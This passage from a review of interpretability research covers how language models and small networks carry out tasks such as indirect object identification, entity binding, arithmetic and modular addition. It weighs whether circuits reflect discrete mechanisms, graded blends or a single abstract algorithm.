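Tracing a separate circuit for every prompt is a more thorough way to avoid averaging. Franco and colleagues developed a method that does this with only one ordinary run of the model per prompt and explains why each attention head attended to the tokens it did.

An attention head assigns a score to each pair of tokens, which determines how much information it carries from one to the other. If x_d is the list of numbers at the token that receives information and x_s is the list at the token that supplies it, the score is

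x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

The matrix Ω belongs to the head and stays fixed after training. The right-hand side splits it into channels. Channel k contributes a lot when the receiving token has a large component along uₖ and the supplying token has one along vₖ. Earlier heads and MLP blocks wrote those components, so the method can list every pairing of an earlier head or MLP block with a channel. It removes the most influential pairings one by one until the head stops attending to the supplying token. The removed pairings are the signals that caused the head to attend, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

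Signals give a finer description than components. GPT-2 small has 156 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), 10,296 possible connections between them, and 658,944 possible combinations of connection and channel. Franco and colleagues compared prompts at this finest level when they found that GPT-2 small's circuits form two clusters according to the order of the names.

The clearest difference involves head (9,9), which copies the answer to the end of the sentence. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads add a signal to "Kelly" that appears to mark it as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head adds a matching signal to the final "to", and head (9,9) then attends from "to" to "Kelly". The same signal would lead to the wrong name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer,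 Justin, comes first. In that sentence, head (9,9) instead receives broader signals about words in parallel or repeated structures. The combined signals for the two name orders have negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions.

The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the signals themselves. A language model wrote each description from text that strongly activated the signal, and only 63% of the descriptions of GPT-2 signals passed a test of whether they fit such text better than random text.

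The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for deciding whether the mechanisms are discrete. Franco and colleagues used two name orders and 15 wordings, and there is no order halfway between "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". The clean split shows that name order strongly affects how GPT-2 small does the task, but a gap between clusters is less surprising when the inputs have a gap too. Pythia-160M's clusters followed the wording instead. If each new style of wording produces another cluster, the number of clusters will depend on how many styles the researcher writes.

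Rai and colleagues didn't find GPT-2 small's split in the larger models they studied either. Their clusters roughly followed name order in GPT-2 small, but examples with the two name orders fell into the same cluster in both Qwen and Llama.

When a task is translated into several languages, its circuits can form nested groups, which are something between a short list of mechanisms and a continuum. Franco and colleagues traced the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits separated first by name order and then, within each order, mostly by language, though Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others. The distance between circuits correlated strongly with how distantly related the languages are (r = 0.88), but there were only six language pairs. A researcher could divide these same circuits into two mechanisms by name order,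 or into about eight by also separating the languages.

### Components recur and neurons vary

The choice of unit can reverse the answer. Li and Subramani traced circuits for 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions. They defined a prompt's circuit as the top 10% of units by attribution score, and a task's circuit as every unit that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

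Consistency is measured by reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If a prompt's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them are in the task's circuit, the share for that prompt is 75%. Specificity is measured by how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is ablated than when other tasks' circuits are. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the specificity gap is 2 points.

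| Unit | Median reuse across prompts | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Nearly every example of a task seems to go through the same circuit when the circuit's units are heads and blocks, but examples of unrelated tasks seem to go through it too. When the units are neurons, tasks have their own circuits, but the circuits for two examples of the same task overlap little.

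The high figure for components is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than it looks. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A prompt's circuit has about 23 components, or a tenth of the total, and in the two Gemma models the task circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 20, or 87%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, and one was a head that mostly attended to the start of the text. The shared components may do general work that almost any prompt requires, and they can contain many finer mechanisms.

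Prompts for the same task may still share a strategy, despite the low figure for neurons. Even the model with the fewest neurons has 229,376, so a prompt's circuit contains about 23,000, and 3.9% of that is roughly 900. Ablating the recurring neurons usually did serious damage to their own task and much less to others. This suggests that a task's circuits share a small core of neurons, while most of their neurons vary from prompt to prompt. Some of that variation could reflect the particular words or numbers in a prompt, and some could be noise, since the method always selects 10% of neurons, however few matter. The exception was indirect object identification, where ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

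Li and Subramani tested feature circuits only in Gemma 2 2B, where the circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani used two methods, which differ in how they trace influence backwards from the output. The circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks. Both methods showed the broad contrast between components and neurons, so that contrast is more trustworthy than the membership of any one circuit. Li and Subramani ask whether the field should replace the fixed circuit with a "soft" or "fuzzy" one that varies across inputs.

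### Many circuits for the same job

A search can return very different circuits even when the model, the prompts and the units stay the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for sets of edges that could perform indirect object identification with all other edges zeroed out. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

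Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, and argue that all of them are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. The evidence for low overlap is strong, but some of their own results count against treating the two circuits as independent mechanisms. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, which is about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges were essential or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

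Other results suggest that the shared edges account for most of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers ran the penalised search 20 times, and the resulting circuits had only 11 edges in common, but those edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three edges were enough for 86.7%. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output.

This tiny circuit probably works by counting how often each name appears. The part of the head that sets its attention receives no input, so the head must attend equally to every word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to, so it would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If that is right, the three edges solve the task without computing who gave what to whom. The whole model may work differently from this fragment.

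The three edges are not strictly necessary. When Chen and colleagues banned them, their search could not find an accurate circuit for all the prompts together, but it did find accurate ones for the Mary-first and John-first prompts separately. They take this as evidence that the task has no indispensable core. The result also fits the finding that GPT-2 small receives different signals for the two name orders. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier, because the correct name always comes first in one group and second in the other. The new circuits may just choose a name by its position.

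The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. It proves that low-overlap circuits exist under certain assumptions, including that edges' contributions roughly add up and that the model favors the right answer by a wide margin. Suppose, in a toy model, that 20 edges each add 0.5 to the logit difference, and any total above 3 reliably gives the right answer. Any seven edges are then enough. There are 77,520 possible sets of seven, and some have no edges in common. But the model normally adds up all 20 contributions every time, so these sets are not separate mechanisms.

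With another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to choose the right name, and the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they required circuits to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from requiring them to reproduce very little of what the model does.

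A search can find several equally faithful circuits for the same task, so the number of circuits it finds is not a count of mechanisms. This also weakens some of the evidence from transfer. If a circuit found on names fails on letters, another equally faithful circuit for names might have succeeded. Repeating the search within each variant would show how often that happens.

Intervening on the full model would be a more direct test. A researcher could take a prompt that names Mary first and replace the signals entering head (9,9) with the "second item" signals from a John-first prompt. If GPT-2 small uses a different cue for each name order, the change should push it towards "John", the second name in the pair.

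## Does a model pick one mechanism for an input or blend several?

When all of a model's mechanisms lead to the same answer, you can't tell from the answer whether the model used one of them or several. Researchers can test this by making the mechanisms lead to different answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) did this in *Mixing Mechanisms* for entity binding, the task of tracking which things in a text belong together, as in the questions about eight boxes.

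### Three ways to answer "Who loves pie?"

Suppose a prompt says "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe three mechanisms that could lead to "Ann":

- **Positional:** "pie" is in the second clause, so the model retrieves the person from the second clause.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for the clause that contains "pie" and retrieves the person from it.
- **Reflexive:** the model follows a pointer that leads straight to "Ann". It stored this pointer at "pie" while reading the list, and the "pie" in the question picks it up.

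The reflexive mechanism is needed because the lexical mechanism can work only when the answer comes after the word in the question. The lexical mechanism needs the answer's token to carry a copy of that word, and attention heads carry information only forwards through the text. It can work for "What does Ann love?", because "pie" comes after "Ann", but not when the question names "pie" and the answer is "Ann".

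### Making the mechanisms disagree

The experiment uses pairs of prompts such as these:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

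The researchers ran the model on the second prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token. They took it from a layer where the model had gathered the information it needed to find the answer but had not yet retrieved it. They then patched it into the same place in the original run, so that the model searched the original list with the wrong instructions. Each mechanism now leads to a different word:

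- The positional signal is "clause 2", which gives "jam".
- The lexical signal is "Ann", which gives "ale".
- The reflexive signal is a pointer to "pie", which gives "pie".
- If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

"Pie" is ambiguous because it is also the second prompt's answer, so the patch might have copied it across. The researchers therefore changed the second prompt's answer to "cod", which does not occur in the original prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod". We would expect this if the patch carried a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to in the original prompt. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

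### Position matters most at the ends of a list

In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost completely controlled answers at the beginning and end of the list in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. The reflexive mechanism contributed more there when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism contributed more when it came last. Many other answers matched none of the three mechanisms but came from clauses close to the one the positional signal indicated. This suggests that the positional signal becomes less precise in the middle of a list.

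Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. As they lengthened the list from 3 to 20 clauses, the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of the list. Padding the shorter lists with filler text made little difference, so the number of clauses seems to matter more than the length of the text.

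The three signals also affect one another. When the lexical and positional signals favoured nearby clauses, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional one weaker, but neither affected the other when they favoured distant clauses. The reflexive signal suppressed the lexical signal when the two favoured nearby clauses.

An invented example shows how gradual changes in these signals can look like a switch. Suppose a researcher patches a model at four places, each closer to the middle of the list than the last. The positional signal favours "jam", the lexical signal favours "ale", and the reflexive signal favours "pie". The table gives each word's logit.

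| Place | Jam | Ale | Pie | Probability of jam | Probability of ale | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 91% | 5% | jam |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 76% | 15% | jam |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 48% | 40% | jam |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 21% | 68% | ale |

The positional signal falls by 0.8 at each step and the lexical signal rises by 0.6, but the answer stays the same three times and then changes. On an ordinary prompt, all three signals would favour the same word, so its logit would fall from 6.0 to 5.4 and the answer would not change.

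### Does a good fit show that there are three mechanisms?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to reproduce the patched model's answers by adding up the three signals. If the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms favour clauses P, L and R, their formula gives the item in clause i a score of

score(i) = w · bell(i, P) + lex(L) · 1(i = L) + ref(R) · 1(i = R)

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms each support a single item. The positional term is a bell curve centred on P, with a width that depends on P, so it also supports neighbouring items.

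P, L and R have 8,000 possible combinations in a list of 20. The researchers made 150 patches for each combination, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the formula to 70% of the averages. The table shows how well different versions of the formula matched Gemma 2 2B on one task. A score of 1 means identical probabilities.

| Version | Answer first in clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
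|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All items equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 95% agreement is the average of the top row. It measures the similarity between two sets of probabilities, not the share of answers the formula predicted. Treating every item as equally likely scores about 0.5 on this measure.

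The formula has only three terms, but for a list of 20 it has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three numbers that set the width of the curve. That is still very few for 8,000 sets of 20 probabilities, and the formula did well on combinations it had not seen during fitting, so the model's behaviour does have a compact description. But the formula fits well even though it has no term for the way the signals boost and suppress one another, so a high score doesn't show that the description is complete.

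The fit also can't distinguish blending from switching, because the researchers used averages. At place 3 in the invented example, a blending model gives "jam" a probability of 48%, "ale" 40% and "pie" 12% on every run. A switching model would produce the same averages if it used the positional mechanism in 48 of 100 runs, the lexical one in 40 and the reflexive one in 12.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of blending. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the other signals, the model consistently chose the item both pointed to, even in the middle of the list. If the model used only one mechanism at a time, it should still have chosen a neighbouring item in some of the runs where it relied on the blurred positional signal. Switching between mechanisms could explain this result only if the agreement also changed which mechanism the model chose.

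The strongest evidence that the mechanisms are real comes from blocking separate routes through the model. The reflexive mechanism requires the question word to retrieve a pointer from the list, whereas the lexical mechanism can start from the word itself. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the question word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, accuracy fell to 6% on questions that need the reflexive mechanism. On questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90% even when they stopped the question word from attending to any item in the list.

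Changing a model's design can also weaken one mechanism and leave another intact. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same patching test to 22 models from eight families, on 29 tasks. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the share that matched the positional one ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models that encode word position the same way at every layer, and in none of the nine that vary the encoding between layers.

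To isolate the cause, they compared small models with the same training settings. Some layers in these models attend only to nearby text and others to the whole text. Removing the position encoding from the whole-text layers had these effects:

| Measure | With encoding | Without encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the positional mechanism | 19.4% | 10.0% |
| Answers that match the lexical mechanism | 46.6% | 68.6% |
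| Accuracy of reading an item's list position from the activations | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy of reading the object paired with it | 98.8% | 99.4% |

This is hard to explain if "positional" and "lexical" are just two labels for one process. But it is only half of a double dissociation, since nobody weakened the lexical mechanism while sparing the positional one. The test also assigns each answer to a single mechanism, so it identifies the strongest signal but doesn't measure how close the others were in strength.

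The case for treating the three mechanisms as a convenient description is that the experiment was built around them. Its prompts are designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer, and all other answers are grouped as a remainder. That remainder was 20% to 32% of answers in the small models just described. *Mixing Mechanisms* uses the bell curve to account for much of its own remainder. A different experiment might divide the same computation differently, and there may be mechanisms beyond these three. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds separate internal "slots" for the current entity and the previous one, and suggests that newer frontier models may have more sophisticated ways of binding.

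*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) provides the best evidence for a continuum. The researchers studied passages that state several facts about several people, such as where each was born and now lives. In Llama-3-8B, the activations at the answer words formed a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the type of fact. When the researchers gradually moved an answer's activation across this grid, the answer's logit fell smoothly with distance from its original cell, and the predicted answer changed at the boundaries between cells. Moving the activations in random directions had little effect.

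The activations from ordinary text formed a grid, and a smooth response to artificial changes does not show that ordinary text produces the states in between. Dai and colleagues also chose a question format that stops the model from simply matching words, so their result describes one mechanism in isolation. The result is compatible with a graded mixture of mechanisms in which the positional one is continuous.

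For entity binding, a graded mixture of mechanisms therefore seems more likely than switching between them, but the number of mechanisms is less certain. Even in the fitted formula, two mechanisms are almost enough when the answer comes first or last in its clause.

### Partial answers that add up

Each binding mechanism can produce a complete answer by itself, at least for some questions, but in other tasks a model blends parts that can't.

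In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found an early example of blending in how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts. They measured each attention head's direct effect on the logits and split that effect by the words the head attended to. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read mostly from "Colosseum" and promoted facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of which fact the prompt was about. Other heads read mostly from "country" and promoted many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". A group of mixed heads did both, and the MLP blocks also promoted countries in general. "Italy" got the highest logit because all of these components promoted it.

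The paper illustrates this with a model that must recognise multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 or 9, and −1.5 for 7. Neither circuit can solve the task alone, but the total is positive for every multiple of 6 and negative for every other number.

The boundaries between the types of head depend partly on the choice of cut-off. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if its effect from the subject was more than ten times its effect from the relation, a relation head if the ratio was reversed, and a mixed head otherwise. A cut-off of five would have produced fewer mixed heads in the same model.

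A larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, also combines partial answers when it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's MLP blocks with a more interpretable substitute and traced which features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to "near 92". A parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1.

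The substitute is only indirect evidence of how the original model works, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the original. The same last-digit features were active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

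Each of these paths does only part of the addition, so it would be misleading to call them two strategies. Another of their examples is closer to two strategies. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model inferred "Texas" and then "Austin", but a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin" was also active on the same prompt. Such examples don't show how common blending is, since the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

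### A bag of heuristics

The number of parts can be far larger. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit in Llama-3-8B with a faithfulness of 0.96. In the circuit's later layers, the 200 or so most important neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

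Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to a last digit, a remainder or a property of one of the inputs. Several rules together can identify an answer that none of them specifies alone. For example, only 158, 168 and 178 lie between 150 and 180 and end in 8, and a third rule favouring numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would single out 158.

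The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic, then disabled one type at a time. On prompts where the disabled heuristic should apply, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. The model often still answered correctly because other heuristics supported the right answer.

The prompts that the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, but the heuristics' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. Success therefore depends on total support, as in a graded mixture. But the model uses a different selection from thousands of neurons for each prompt, which is closer to recombining parts than to blending a few strategies.

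Nikankin and colleagues devised the types of heuristic by looking at neurons' activity, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. However, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, words and code in three Llama models and found that neurons mostly kept the same heuristics across these formats, though less so for division.

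Later work also disputes whether a collection of rules is the right description. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that represents numbers on several circles at once. On a circle that repeats every 5 numbers, 14 shares a point with 4, 9 and 19, and a circle that repeats every 20 separates them. The paper treats these parallel computations as parts of one reliable algorithm. Remainder rules and positions on a circle carry much the same information, so "bag of heuristics" and "algorithm" could describe the same parts at different levels. The two descriptions lead to different predictions for unfamiliar sums, where an algorithm should keep working but a collection of memorised rules may fail on some.

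Carrying in addition is a difficult case for both views. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that carries remain hard even for frontier models, and questions whether the addition circuits found so far are unique or faithful. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that activations are arranged continuously around ten anchors, one for each digit, and that errors concentrate between the anchors. Small changes in a smooth computation could produce such errors without a change of strategy.

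Some models may nevertheless switch methods for addition. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula that predicts how accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. The formula fitted DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The paper suggests that Pro may choose different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted Pro too. This evidence is indirect, because the prescribed method also made the model write out its intermediate steps, which could itself explain the better fit.

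### Sound mechanisms that lose

If a model adds up several mechanisms, it can give a wrong answer even though one of them is right. Rai, Moran and colleagues found this in *Failure by Interference* (2025), using code that needed one to four closing parentheses. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, and checked which of the four options each attention head and neuron promoted most.

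Most of the accurate components worked for only one number of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy for one number, six did so for two, and one did so for all four. That last head was almost 100% accurate, while the whole model averaged 96%, so the rest of the model sometimes outweighed the head's correct output.

The researchers then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. They strengthened the same heads on every prompt, and accuracy on one and two parentheses did not fall, so a general push towards longer strings of parentheses cannot explain the gain. The method worked less well on arithmetic, raising Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35% but leaving GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition.

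These results show that components compete at the output, but they do not show how many separate mechanisms produce that competition. The analysis covers only components that write directly to the logits and assumes that their contributions can be summed. A reliable head and an unreliable one could both depend on the same earlier count of open parentheses. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%. The two sets could be separate mechanisms, or both could pass on the result of a single mechanism. Tracing each set's inputs back through earlier layers would help to tell which.

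## Do networks that learn modular addition use different algorithms?

Language models use so many parts to do arithmetic that nobody has accounted for all of them. Smaller networks that learn only one kind of sum are easier to study, and researchers can sometimes write almost the whole computation as a formula. They often study modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. The number subtracted, here 12, is called the modulus, p.

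Researchers disagree about how many algorithms networks learn, even for modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two main algorithms and argues that small changes to a network's design determine which one it learns. Several later papers argue that the two are versions of the same algorithm.

### From circles to answers

A network first converts each number into a list of learned values, called its embedding. The training data never states that 11 comes just before 0 on a 12-hour clock, but studies of this task consistently find numbers arranged in circles, as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the coordinates

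(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face. With k = 5, adding 1 means turning 150°, so the numbers appear in a different order. Most networks learn several circles with different frequencies.

Suppose the network has to add a and b, which are at angles x and y on one of these circles. The first algorithm, the Clock, adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

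cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A similar identity gives sin(x + y). The network then scores every possible answer c by how closely its position matches the result:

Clock logit for c ∝ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

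cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

Its direction depends on half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite pizza slices. To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The result is the Clock formula with an extra factor:

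Pizza logit for c ∝ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor causes a problem when two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 7 and 1, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. The table shows the logits for 8 + 2.

| Formula | c = 10 (correct) | c = 9 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | −1 |
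| Pizza, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pizza, k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza, k = 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Since a − b is 6, the Pizza factor is |cos(πk/2)|, which is zero for every odd k. For even k the factor is 1, but numbers 6 apart share a position on the circle. So 10 and 4 tie at every frequency, and combining frequencies can't separate them.

When the modulus is odd, no two numbers sit exactly opposite each other on a circle. With p = 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, the factor never falls below 0.027. Because 59 is also prime, no two numbers share a point on any circle, whereas with p = 15 and k = 3, the numbers 0, 5 and 10 would coincide.

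Using several frequencies makes the answer more reliable. If a − b is 29, the factor is only 0.027 at k = 1 but 0.999 at k = 2. Extra frequencies also separate the correct answer from its neighbours. At k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994 times as much as the correct one, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. At k = 17, the ratio is −0.24.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

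Zhong and colleagues first compared two small transformers. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention weights fixed at the same value for both numbers, so its attention layer could only add the embeddings. They used two tests:

- **Gradient symmetry** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The responses match in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. The average similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.
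- **Distance irrelevance** checks whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It divides the typical spread among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs, so a low value suggests the Pizza. The scores were 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

The researchers also isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

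They then trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, with a clear transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, probably because attention helps a network multiply, while extra width mainly strengthens the layers that favour the Pizza. All the networks in this comparison answered every held-out sum correctly, so the change did not show up in their accuracy. Some networks near the transition may be hybrids, with both Clock and Pizza circles.

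The fixed-attention network ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. It was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. It also had extra circles at twice the frequencies of its main ones, which place nearly opposite numbers next to each other. Removing these extra circles at the end of training lowered accuracy only to 99.7%, so they were mostly redundant by then.

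### A Pizza that looks like a Clock

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP block doubles the angle, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, give a fuller account of how its neurons do it. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, which sets the sums it responds to most. If σ = 2πk(a + b)/p and γ = 2πkc/p, the neuron's contribution to the logit for c is roughly proportional to

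max(0, cos(σ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ)

multiplied by the Pizza factor. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area, over all phases from −π to π, is

∫ max(0, cos(σ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(σ − γ)

The right-hand side is proportional to the Clock formula, and the Pizza factor turns it into the Pizza formula. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the rectangles' total area was within 3–5% of the exact area. On this account, the neurons are samples from a continuous range, and dividing them into separate procedures would be arbitrary.

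The network had fixed attention, so it should have used the Pizza algorithm, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its complete logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. A ReLU's output equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. When Yip and colleagues counted only the absolute-value part, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

The explanation is a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

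−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This term helps most when the Pizza factor is close to zero. If the term were a quarter as strong as the main term, the combined factor would range from 0.75 for equal numbers to 0.25 for opposite ones, instead of from 1 to 0. The companion circles follow the same formula. Someone who examined only this network's logits would call it a Clock, even though its main computation is a Pizza.

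### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, a number's remainders can identify it. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers below 91 with the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

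A neuron that follows a cosine can pick out a coset. With p = 12 and frequency 4, the function cos(2π · 4a/12) equals 1 for 0, 3, 6 and 9, and −0.5 for every other number. With p = 13 there are no such groups, because 13 is prime, but the same frequency still produces something similar:

| Number | 4 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π · 4a/13) | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

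The numbers in the table form a chain that goes up in steps of 3, wrapping around at 13, and the six numbers left out all have negative values. McCracken and colleagues call such a chain an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different chains that contain the answer, and together they identify it.

Renumbering the inputs by their place in the chain turns any frequency into frequency 1. After this relabelling, neurons from an ordinary MLP and from Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks looked alike. McCracken and colleagues estimate that a network needs only about ln(p) frequencies, which is 4.1 for p = 59. The number of separate remainders in the exact theorem has a similar logarithmic limit. For p = 66, where exact cosets exist, networks tended to favour the frequencies that produce them.

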